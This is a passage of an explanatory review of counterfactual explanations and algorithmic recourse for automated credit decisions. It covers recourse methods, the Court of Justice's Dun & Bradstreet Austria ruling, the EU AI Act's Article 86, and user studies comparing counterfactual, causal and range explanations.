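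Recourse researchers try to close this gap. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can influence. Its method works for linear models such as the lending formula. Someone first specifies which inputs can change, in which direction and how far. For instance, people cannot change their age at will, and they can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The computer then either finds the easiest permitted change that would reverse the decision or proves that none exists.

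An ordinary counterfactual search cannot prove that an applicant has no recourse, because it may miss a change that would work. For example, an applicant with four missed payments might need an income of 75,000 under the lending formula but realistically be able to earn at most 60,000. This applicant has no way to get the loan, even if they understand the whole formula, and a method that can provide the proof would certify this.

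Where recourse does exist, Ustun and colleagues propose giving people a list of options, which they call a flipset. In their invented example, any one of three changes would be enough to reverse the decision: cutting the number of credit cards from five to three, reducing a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

Someone still has to decide what counts as realistic and how much effort each option takes. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely checked the usual measures of a good counterfactual with real users. The best action may also not require the applicant to change. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes an imaginary homeowner, Mario, who could get approval by repaying over 20 years instead of 10.

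### Changes that bring other changes

A counterfactual usually assumes that everything else stays the same. Barocas and colleagues point out that a new job may raise an applicant's income but also reset their length of employment to zero, so the lender may refuse them again. The applicant may not have known that length of employment counted, because it was not in the counterfactual. Waiting for a raise in their current job improves both income and length of employment, so a smaller increase in income would be enough.

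Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose that the computer should search for actions, and work out everything that would follow from each one. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The two nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the balance, and that would be enough, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is two and a half times as large as necessary.

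Advice that ignores side effects can also fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that moves its rice field uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher altitude. The temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres climbed, which may cancel the benefit.

To give this kind of advice, the lender needs a causal model of its applicants' lives, including how much they save. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided one, because such models are hard to build and harder to explain to lay people. They also had a good reason to treat inputs as independent when the aim is to find mistakes, since correcting a salary that a clerk mistyped does not change the applicant's bank balance. To contest the decision, the applicant in the example would need to show that their true salary was $100,000, because $85,000 with the same balance would still fall short. The $85,000 figure is the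 right one for planning a change, because earning more would also raise the applicant's balance.

### When the lender updates the model

Following advice takes time, and lenders regularly retrain their models. If the lender in the invented example raised its threshold from 1.0 to 1.1, an applicant who had reached 37,500 would now need 40,000. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that updates could invalidate advice from the leading methods, including causal ones, whether the new data came from a later period, a different place or a corrected version of the old records. It also proved that advice that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail after an update.

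Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, respond by searching for changes that would still work if the model shifted somewhat. In the lending example, the lender would tell the applicant to aim for 40,000 from the start. They prove that the extra effort required has an upper limit. Some applicants would still do more than they needed to, because the threshold may never move.

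The advice can itself cause the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a model to choose software engineers for interview. The model favours people who have a master's degree and people who often post code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Applicants learn something by earning a degree, so it should remain a sign of skill. But free tools can post meaningless code every day. If many rejected applicants used them, activity on GitHub would stop indicating skill, and a retrained model would ignore it. Opening an empty savings account to satisfy a flipset could stop helping credit applicants for the same reason.

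König and colleagues show mathematically and in experiments that both ordinary counterfactuals and causal advice like Karimi's can be self-defeating in this way. They recommend advising people only on changes that would make them better qualified, such as earning the degree. This keeps applicants from wasting effort, but the lender must know which inputs cause people to repay and which are only correlated with repayment.

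Wachter and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, in which the lender agrees by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. The lender then bears the risk of updates instead of the applicant, and may have to lend to people who have only opened an empty account.

### The lender's choice of what to reveal

Even with better search methods, a lender can still choose which true explanation to give. Barocas and colleagues describe how a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan with a high interest rate, without mentioning that a different change would lead to a lower one. The applicant might think the high rate is the only one available. A lender could also mention only the easiest change, hiding that the decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race.

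To choose which changes to suggest in the applicant's interest, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their autonomy.

Giving applicants many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, would leave more of the choice to them, but it would also reveal the model. Under the invented lending formula, an applicant with one missed payment needs an income of 37,500, and an applicant with two needs 50,000. If they compared letters, they could guess the lender's entire rule, which is that an applicant needs 25,000 plus 12,500 for each missed payment. Lenders who worry about copying or gaming have a reason to say less.

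Barocas and colleagues therefore want lenders to at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

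CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to provide it. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but lost in court in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. When she tried to have the ruling enforced, the City Council of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing more since the ruling. She went to court again.

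The Vienna court noticed that the explanation CK received showed her to have very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An expert advised the court that the company should give her the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert said the company should also list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

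In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such binding right. However, the Court accepted that the form of explanation they recommended, telling applicants what change in their data would have led to a different result, could be sufficient.

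The Court of Justice ruled that a company can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not legally binding, adds that people should also understand how the company used their data.

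The judges did not forbid companies from disclosing a formula, and people might understand a short one, such as the two-input pricing model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested.

The Court of Justice then came close to endorsing counterfactuals. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls this a good method and refers readers to Wachter and colleagues. (Despite the commentary's title, the ruling does not prohibit disclosure.)

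This part of the judgment allows lenders to use counterfactuals but does not require them to, and one short counterfactual may not be enough. "With an income of 37,500 you would have got the loan" does not reveal that the lender also used missed payments, so the applicant would not know which of their data had counted. The Court also held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. An explanation that the lender chose because it was easy to act on may not help them much to do either.

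CK's case shows why contesting matters. She had reason to think that what the company told her was wrong, but she could not run the model to check. The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that denied people access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

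### Principal reasons and the AI Act

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Barocas and colleagues report that, as of 2019, a lender had to send a refused applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. The sample form included phrases such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The notice did not have to say how much these factors would need to change, or even in which direction.

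Official guidance suggested two ways to choose the reasons. One was to find the inputs on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. In the invented lending example, this calculation also produces the feature importance scores, so the notice would list the missed payment first.

The other way was to compare the applicant with people who had only just passed. Suppose those people earned 39,000 on average and had each missed one payment. The refused applicant would match them on payments and fall 0.36 behind on income, so the lender would cite income in the notice. The choice of comparison affects the reason given, just as the choice of scaling affects counterfactuals, and the applicant never learns which comparison the lender used.

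Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different purposes. Applicants can use principal reasons to see what counted most against them, which may help them spot discrimination, and a counterfactual to see what would have been enough for approval. A notice could include both, and Ustun and colleagues propose attaching a flipset, which lists changes that would reverse the decision.

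Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, also gives people the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses, explains that this duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, not on the developer. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, whereas the GDPR's safeguards apply to decisions based solely on automated processing.

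It is less clear when people can use this right. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, which include credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems of this type as 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026.

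According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that applicants have to wait until December 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU who are refused by a machine alone can still rely on the right that CK won.

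## A drink-driving app: counterfactual against causal explanations

A lender can explain a refusal by telling the applicant what would have changed the decision (a counterfactual explanation) or what caused it (a causal explanation). By 2022 researchers had proposed more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, but a review of 117 papers found that only 21% included any test with users. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports a user test that compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones.

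The researchers expected counterfactuals to help more than causal explanations. Psychologists have found that a counterfactual makes people think of both what happened and what could have happened, while a causal statement makes them think only of what happened. In one eye-tracking study, people who heard a counterfactual looked at several pictures, while those who heard a causal statement looked at one. Thinking about two possibilities takes more effort, but it might show more clearly what difference an input makes.

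### Three texts about one driver

The participants tried out SafeLimit, an app that predicted whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The researchers simulated it with a standard formula that estimates blood alcohol. The app used five facts: sex, weight, units of alcohol, time spent drinking, and whether the stomach was full or empty. One practice case was Sarah, a 64-kilogram woman who had drunk four units in 90 minutes on a full stomach. The app classified her as over the limit.

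The 127 participants were in three groups, which read different texts alongside the app's answers.

| Group | People | Text for a case like Sarah's |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | With 3 units instead of 4, she would have been under the limit |
| Causal | 43 | She is over the limit because she drank 4 units |
| Control | 43 | She is over the limit |

In the training phase, participants judged whether each of 40 people was over or under the limit, or answered "don't know". After each judgement, they saw the right answer and their group's text. In the test phase, they judged 40 new people without seeing answers or explanations. Each test question asked them to consider one particular fact, such as the person's weight.

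Even the control group could learn a good deal, since it saw 40 cases with the right answers. It lacked only a hint about which fact was decisive.

### A small gain in accuracy and a larger one in approval

The accuracy figures below combine both phases. Satisfaction and trust each come from eight questions, with totals between 8 and 40.

| Measure | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
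| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust in the app | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals predicted the app's answers significantly better than the control group, but by fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. Warren and colleagues report this effect as 0.22 standard deviations, although their own averages and spreads imply about 0.57. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either other group's.

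The researchers also found a significant trend in the order counterfactual, causal, control. A trend test can be significant when only the counterfactual and control conditions differ, so this result doesn't establish that counterfactuals beat causal explanations.

In their ratings, the counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app more, although it had not clearly learned more about the app. Warren and colleagues see an ethical risk in this gap between subjective and objective measures, because an explanation could make people feel better about a system without helping them understand it better.

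However, the counterfactual group's ratings were not significantly higher than those of the control group, which had read no explanation. Much of the gap between the counterfactual and causal groups comes from how little people liked the causal texts. Each person read only one kind of text, so nobody chose counterfactuals over causal explanations.

Warren and colleagues suspect that people disliked the causal texts because these texts added nothing new. Participants could already see that Sarah had drunk four units. A counterfactual added that three units would have kept her under the limit. The counterfactual group in effect got a second solved example with every case, or 80 by the end of training instead of 40. Surprisingly, this did not give them a clear lead over the causal group. The extra examples also mean that the experiment compared different amounts of information as well as different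 wordings.

### Two values or sixty

Sex and stomach fullness were categorical features, each with two possible values. Units, weight and drinking time were continuous features, which can take many values along a scale. Between the training and test phases, participants improved on the cases about sex and stomach fullness but not on the others. In the test phase, they were most accurate on the cases about sex.

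Warren and colleagues think the number of values matters more than the type of feature. In the experiment, drinking time took 60 different values and weight took 36. People did better on units, which varied less, than on either.

A counterfactual about a continuous feature is also hard to apply to anyone else. Sarah's three units would not be the right limit for a heavier man who had been drinking all evening. This problem is smaller when a feature has only two values, and readers can almost work out the counterfactual from the causal explanation. Someone who reads that a driver was over the limit because of an empty stomach can guess that a full stomach would have helped.

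The researchers conclude that people understand explanations about categorical features more easily. Their data support the slightly different claim that categorical features made the app easier to predict, with or without explanations. The control group, whose texts never mentioned a feature, showed much the same pattern.

For credit decisions, Warren and colleagues suggest that advice to move from a "bad" to a "good" credit score may be easier to follow than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. They recommend using categorical features where these would change the outcome equally well. But an applicant who wants to reach "good" still needs to know where it begins. People also cannot always change the features that are easiest to understand, such as sex, which was the easiest in the experiment.

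Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers this experiment and two later ones, with 136 and 211 people. It reports that, across all three, counterfactuals improved understanding and had a slight advantage over causal explanations, and that users preferred them. It also develops a method that generates only counterfactuals about categorical features.

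### Predicting the app or deciding for oneself

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) made the two explanations more alike. Their counterfactual was that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and their causal explanation was that she was under it because she drank few units. Neither included a number, so the counterfactual no longer provided an exact second example.

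Participants read and rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, then predicted the app's answers in 16 new cases. Some used SafeLimit, and others used ChemSafe, an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with unfamiliar labels. For example, units of alcohol became units of pH.

The 177 participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the app's output equally well after either kind. Familiarity with the topic made a bigger difference. People were right 66% of the time about drinking and driving and 56% of the time about chemicals, when guessing would give 50%.

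In a second experiment, 173 other people imagined that the details described their own situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are more useful to people planning their own actions than to people predicting someone else's decisions.

The detailed results make this less reassuring. Compared with people who had read causal explanations, the counterfactual group was about 15 percentage points more accurate when the app classified going ahead as safe, and about 8 points less accurate when it did not. There were only two possible answers, so both differences mean that the counterfactual group was more willing to drive or handle the chemical. That raised its overall score, but it also led the group to make the dangerous mistake of going ahead in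 unsafe cases more often.

Another reason, Celar and Byrne suggest, is that people may learn most from whichever explanation mentions the bad outcome. That is the counterfactual when a driver is under the limit and the causal explanation when a driver is over it. A general increase in willingness to go ahead would produce much the same pattern.

In two final experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the researchers reversed all of the app's answers and explanations. Counterfactuals now had no advantage in ratings or accuracy. People agreed with the faulty drink-driving app in only 42% or 43% of cases, apparently because they trusted what they already knew. They agreed with the faulty chemical app in 52% or 53% of cases.

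### Learning to feed aliens

*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) removed prior knowledge altogether by testing people in an online game about feeding aliens. Players could put up to six leaves of each of five plants in a meal, which allows more than 16,000 combinations. A model calculated how much the pack would grow or shrink. In one version, adding up to five leaves of one plant helped the pack grow, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of another.

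The game had 12 rounds. After every second round, all the players saw a summary of their last two meals, and some also saw a counterfactual for each, a similar meal that would have produced a better result. These players did better than those who got only the summary, and they rated the feedback as more useful.

The design of the comparison favoured counterfactuals. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports two experiments with 45 people each. In the first, growth depended on three plants, and players without explanations learned so little that the researchers simplified the rule for the second. A counterfactual also shows players a better meal, which they can copy in the next round to help the aliens without knowing why it works.

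A related experiment gives some reason to take copying seriously. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared two ways of choosing the better meal. The closest counterfactual changed the player's meal as little as possible, while the plausible counterfactual had to be a meal from the model's training data. The researchers expected plausible meals to teach people more because they would show what the data looked like.

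The opposite happened. Among the 74 players in the analysis, the 40 who saw the closest counterfactuals ended up with more aliens than the other 34, although the difference was significant only in the last two rounds. The two groups rated the feedback about equally helpful (3.70 and 3.64 out of 5).

After the game, players had to say which plants had mattered. The group given the closest counterfactuals classified 2.85 of the five plants correctly on average, and the group given plausible counterfactuals classified 3.21. The difference was not significant, but only the second group scored clearly above the 2.5 expected from guessing. The players who did better in the game did not show a better understanding of its rule.

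Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes were easier to learn from because the new meal resembled the player's own. They also point out that newcomers to an alien world don't know which meals are plausible. Loan applicants know much more about their own world. A law student would have good reason to ignore a counterfactual that required an impossible grade average, like the 8.4 that one of Wachter and colleagues' searches produced. The result from the game may therefore not apply to credit.

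A third experiment varied the direction of the counterfactual. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, divided 161 players into groups that saw a better meal, a worse meal, one of each, or no explanation. Those who saw only better meals did best. Those who saw one of each did better than those who saw only worse meals or no explanation. Counterfactuals worked best when they pointed towards what players wanted to achieve, as a counterfactual about a refused loan normally does.

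### What a counterfactual has to beat

Evidence that counterfactuals are better than no explanation is useful to a company that would otherwise explain nothing. A lender choosing between a counterfactual and a causal reason needs a direct comparison, because both might be better than no explanation. The Alien Zoo experiments did not include causal explanations, so they don't provide that comparison. The drink-driving experiments compared the two and found no reliable difference in how well people predicted the app's output.

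Counterfactuals also do not always work better than no explanation. In experiments by Dai and colleagues (2022), summarised by Kuhl and colleagues, people did as well with plain descriptions as with counterfactuals on both farming and abstract tasks, and found the two equally helpful. A 2026 experiment on house prices and loans also found no benefit from point counterfactuals. In Xuan and colleagues' disease-risk study, lay people got only 53% of the answerable statements about a counterfactual right.

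In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami asked people to learn how an abstract system turned three inputs, A, B and C, into an output of a or b. According to Kuhl and colleagues, only people who read why the system had acted as it did performed consistently better across several measures, including how well they felt they understood it. "What if" explanations, which resemble counterfactuals, were less successful, and later accounts of the study differ on whether they helped at all. Kuhl and colleagues say that people given these explanations performed no differently from people given none, while Warren and colleagues say that the explanations improved performance, though not appreciably more than other explanations did.

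Kuhl and colleagues think counterfactuals did better in their game because players had a concrete goal and could apply what they learned immediately. In Lim's study, people read one explanation after another before the test. This difference can't be the whole reason, since SafeLimit also had a separate test phase and its counterfactual group still did slightly better than the control group.

Some results don't clearly support either side. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. It explained its advice with rules, with examples or not at all. The rules helped participants identify which input decided the advice and made them feel they understood the system. But neither rules nor examples helped them predict the advice, and participants tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

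Warren and colleagues cite the success of these rules as evidence for causal explanations, and Kuhl and colleagues cite it as evidence for counterfactuals. Both readings are possible because a rule that recommends a lower dose below a certain blood sugar level gives a cause and also implies that the advice would have been different above that level. A designer choosing between two sentences therefore needs to look at what information each contains, as well as whether it begins with "if" or "because".

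People's preferences are the weakest evidence of all, and they vary with the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in automated homes and offices, such as a light that stayed at 70% brightness. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. Neither kind was a clear favourite. Causal explanations ranked higher when time was short, and counterfactuals ranked higher when people wanted to change something and the explanation suggested how.

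Participants rated the language of causal explanations much clearer than that of counterfactuals (4.24 against 2.94 on average), but the content of counterfactuals slightly more useful (3.65 against 3.53). There were 17 participants, all recruited through personal contacts, and such a small difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance.

The causal and counterfactual explanations also differed in content. The causal explanation for the dim light was that only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual said that connecting a device to the projector would have brought the light to full brightness. In another scene, the causal explanation for a silent speaker said only that no rule had run. People may have ranked the explanations more by the facts they contained than by their form. They also didn't have to operate the room afterwards.

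## House prices and loans: one counterfactual or a range of values

The invented lender could give the refused applicant a point counterfactual, such as "an income of 37,500 would have been enough", or a range counterfactual, such as "any income from 37,500 up would have been enough". Suppose the applicant then finds a job that pays 41,000. With the range counterfactual, the applicant can tell that the lender would now approve the loan if nothing else has changed. The point counterfactual covers only an income of 37,500, although most people would guess that a higher one is fine too.

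That guess can be wrong. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that rates two to four years in a job above five. An applicant who took "three years would have been enough" to mean three years or more could end up with too many. The range "between two and four years" gives the applicant both limits.

Ranges are also incomplete. Under the lending formula, anyone with an income of at least 50,000 and at most two missed payments gets the loan, since the weakest applicant in that group scores 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. But someone with an income of 45,000 and one missed payment scores 1.3 and gets it too, despite falling outside the range. The range guarantees approval for applicants inside it but doesn't show what happens to those outside it, so a reader would be wrong to take 50,000 as the lender's minimum income.

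### Estimating house prices

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of counterfactual on 236 online workers. They randomly gave each person no explanation, feature importance scores, a point counterfactual or a range counterfactual. Each person stayed in one group throughout, although the abstract calls this a within-subjects design, which would mean that everyone tried all four.

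The AI was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It priced houses in an artificial dataset based on the Dutch housing market, using ten inputs such as living area and year of construction. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less. In the range version, each range covered a tenth of the input's full span.

The experiment had three parts. For the first 20 houses, people saw the AI's price and their group's explanation, then estimated the true price. For the next 20, they estimated both the true price and the AI's price before seeing the AI's answer. For the last 30, they chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own, and smaller errors gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

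| Explanation | Error in the first part, compared with no explanation | p-value | Choice of the AI in the last part, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 | No significant difference |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 | No significant difference |
| Range counterfactual | −0.164 | Under 0.05 | Significantly more often |

The error figures are roughly in standard deviations, and a negative number means a better estimate. Only the range group did significantly better than the group with no explanation.

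The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, and the gap between ranges and points was only 0.041. These figures don't support Röber and colleagues' claim that their results "firmly establish the superiority" of ranges. One result was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold and the other just missed it, which can happen when two effects are almost the same size.

It is also doubtful that the first part measured understanding of the model. People could see the AI's price, and in the last part they tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI. The range group could therefore have improved its estimates just by staying closer to the AI's price. The second part was a better test, and in it no group was better than the others at predicting the AI's price or at estimating the true price without the AI's help.

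The clearest result is that the range group relied more on the AI (a coefficient of 3.989 in log-odds, p under 0.01). This probably helped them in this task, since the AI was usually more accurate than they were. Relying as much on a worse model would have lowered their scores. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra trust was warranted.

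In the last part, the researchers hid three of the ten facts for half of the houses. Every group chose the AI more than half the time for these houses, and ranges no longer made a significant difference. People who lacked information about a house apparently turned to the AI regardless of which explanations they had seen.

The counterfactuals may also have been a poor fit for the task. No participant wanted a house to be worth 50,000 less, whereas the most helpful counterfactuals in the alien-feeding game matched the players' goal. In the 2023 AIhub interview *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI*, Ulrike Kuhl suggests that such a match may motivate people more.

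### Loan applications and wiggle room

An experiment on loans gives stronger support for ranges. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the United States to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. The algorithm used the applicant's monthly income, a co-applicant's income, and the size and term of the loan. Half the participants read counterfactuals with a single value, such as an applicant income of $854, and half read ranges, such as $412 to $1,013.

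Everyone answered 12 questions about new cases. Four asked which change was most likely to get an application approved, four asked whether the algorithm would accept a changed application, and four asked which detail of an approved application could most easily change the decision back to a refusal.

| Measure | Point counterfactual | Range counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (0–12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
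| Subjective understanding (0–25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions marked "very likely" (0–4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

All three differences were significant, and people with ranges were also more satisfied and trusted the algorithm more. Guessing would have earned about 4.3 points on the objective test, assuming that any prediction on the right side of the scale counted, so people with point counterfactuals scored not far above chance.

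Their comments help to explain why. Of the 125 people with points, 45 said they judged an application by how close it came to the approved values. One wrote that they checked whether the numbers were "close enough". But an application close to those values can still be refused, while one further away is approved. Of the 127 people with ranges, 59 checked whether each value fell inside its range, and 42 looked for the value with the least room to move, or "wiggle room", as some called it.

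However, the questions favoured the range group. The explanation stayed on the screen, and the researchers built the test cases from its ranges. For the last kind of question, they moved one value close to the end of its approved range. Only people who had been shown ranges could tell where that range ended, so the scores partly reflect which group could see the answers.

An applicant planning to reapply needs those answers, so the advantage matters in practice. The advantage is weaker evidence that ranges teach people how a model works. When Röber and colleagues took the explanation away and asked people to predict what the AI would do, ranges gave no detectable benefit. VanNostrand and colleagues had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell from their experiment how much point counterfactuals helped, if at all.

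Neither kind of counterfactual told people why the algorithm had its limits, so a range makes a confusing rule easier to apply but no easier to accept. In their comments, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about the reasons for the limits, especially when the advice was to earn less or borrow more. One asked why a lender would "want to give you more money while you make less". A few suspected the bank of being predatory.

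### Several examples at once

A lender can also show a few separate counterfactuals. If the invented lender listed approved applicants with incomes of 37,500, 45,000 and 60,000, each with one missed payment, the refused applicant could guess that any income in between would also be approved, but the list would not guarantee it. Unlike a single range, though, a list can include quite different ways to get approved.

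In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) studied explanations that give several counterfactual examples, using a loan application and an interface that showed the examples on cards. They worried that several examples might confuse people who knew little about lending or machine learning, so they added features for comparing them. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, people who saw several counterfactuals had better objective and subjective understanding than people who saw one.

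More examples give people more information, so this result does not show whether the variety helped or just the quantity. Studies of interactive explanations have the same problem, because people who can adjust an explanation usually also see more of the model.

### Choosing how the computer searches

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate control from information. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 64 students of technical subjects spent 30 minutes working out how a model classified cases with five inputs, labelled A to E. Only three of the inputs affected the result. Everyone could pick from the same ten cases and ask for ten new counterfactuals as often as they liked.

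The search used a version of DiCE, the method that looks for a varied set of counterfactuals, with its diversity setting turned off. Sliders could make the search more or less likely to change a given input, or stop it changing that input at all. A real applicant might use one to rule out a change of job. One group set the sliders themselves, the computer set them at random for a second group, and a third group had no sliders.

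| Measure | No sliders | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Control over the sliders did not significantly improve objective understanding or satisfaction. Students who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those without them, but they were more frustrated and felt they understood less. They often used the sliders to exclude inputs, perhaps to make the task more manageable.

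All three groups scored well, which left little room for improvement. Each had about 21 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The inputs also had no meaning, so the students lacked the reason to restrict the search that someone would have if they knew they couldn't move house or earn more this year.

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, reported better results from a method designed around users' limits. They adapted the alien-feeding game so that players had a budget and chose how many leaves of each plant to consider. If the meal was no better, players could press a help button for a counterfactual. One group got suggestions from User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation (UFCE), which looks for small changes within the user's limits. A second group got suggestions from DiCE, and a third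 got no help.

Of the 101 participants, 70 remained in the analysis. Both groups with counterfactuals fed the alien better and were better at identifying the plants that mattered than the group without them. Players with UFCE got significantly higher game scores than players with DiCE, found the suggestions easier to act on and felt more confident in them. But they were no better at identifying the relevant plants, and trust in the system itself did not differ between the three groups.

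Players set their limits in the same way for both methods, although Kölmel and colleagues describe this as a comparison of counterfactuals with and without user feedback. The difference must therefore come from something else, such as how each method searched within those limits. It could also come from uneven exclusions, since the researchers removed eight people from the DiCE group for inattention but only two from the UFCE group.

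### What a change costs the person making it

A computer can stay within an applicant's limits and still recommend the option that the applicant would like least. To avoid this, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* multiplies each change by a personal weight:

cost = sum of (personal weight × size of change ÷ full range of that input)

Suppose an applicant can either earn 5,000 more, where incomes range over 100,000, or borrow 5,000 less, where loans range over 50,000. Without weights, dividing each change by its range gives scores of 0.05 and 0.10, so the computer recommends earning more because it has the lower score. If this person's weights are 0.6 for income and 0.2 for the loan, the scores become 0.03 and 0.02, and the computer recommends borrowing less.

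The researchers first tried using the same weights for everyone. They showed 20 online workers pairs of counterfactuals, one with the smaller unweighted distance and the other with the smaller distance under weights the researchers had chosen. The workers picked the one with the smaller unweighted distance about 64% of the time, so the researchers' weights did worse than no weights. People disagreed too much for any one set of weights to work. One said they would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

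For the main study, the researchers interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, each person imagined 25 refused loan applications and chose between two counterfactuals for each. A standard statistical model of paired choices then gave every input a strength, β, so that

chance of preferring to change input i over input j = e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

An input that someone is reluctant to change gets a low β and therefore a high personal weight. In the second interview, participants chose between a counterfactual that suited their own weights and one with a smaller unweighted distance. They preferred the personal one 80.2% of the time.

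Participants also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. The interviewers found these limits by making a preferred option gradually more demanding until the person refused it or switched to the alternative. One participant would not accept a target credit score above 780, because reaching one would take years of on-time payments. Another could not see their income rising by more than 20% without a new job.

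Precise and rounded targets were about equally popular (49% and 51%), although the researchers had expected people to favour round numbers. One participant said that people "prefer better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers".

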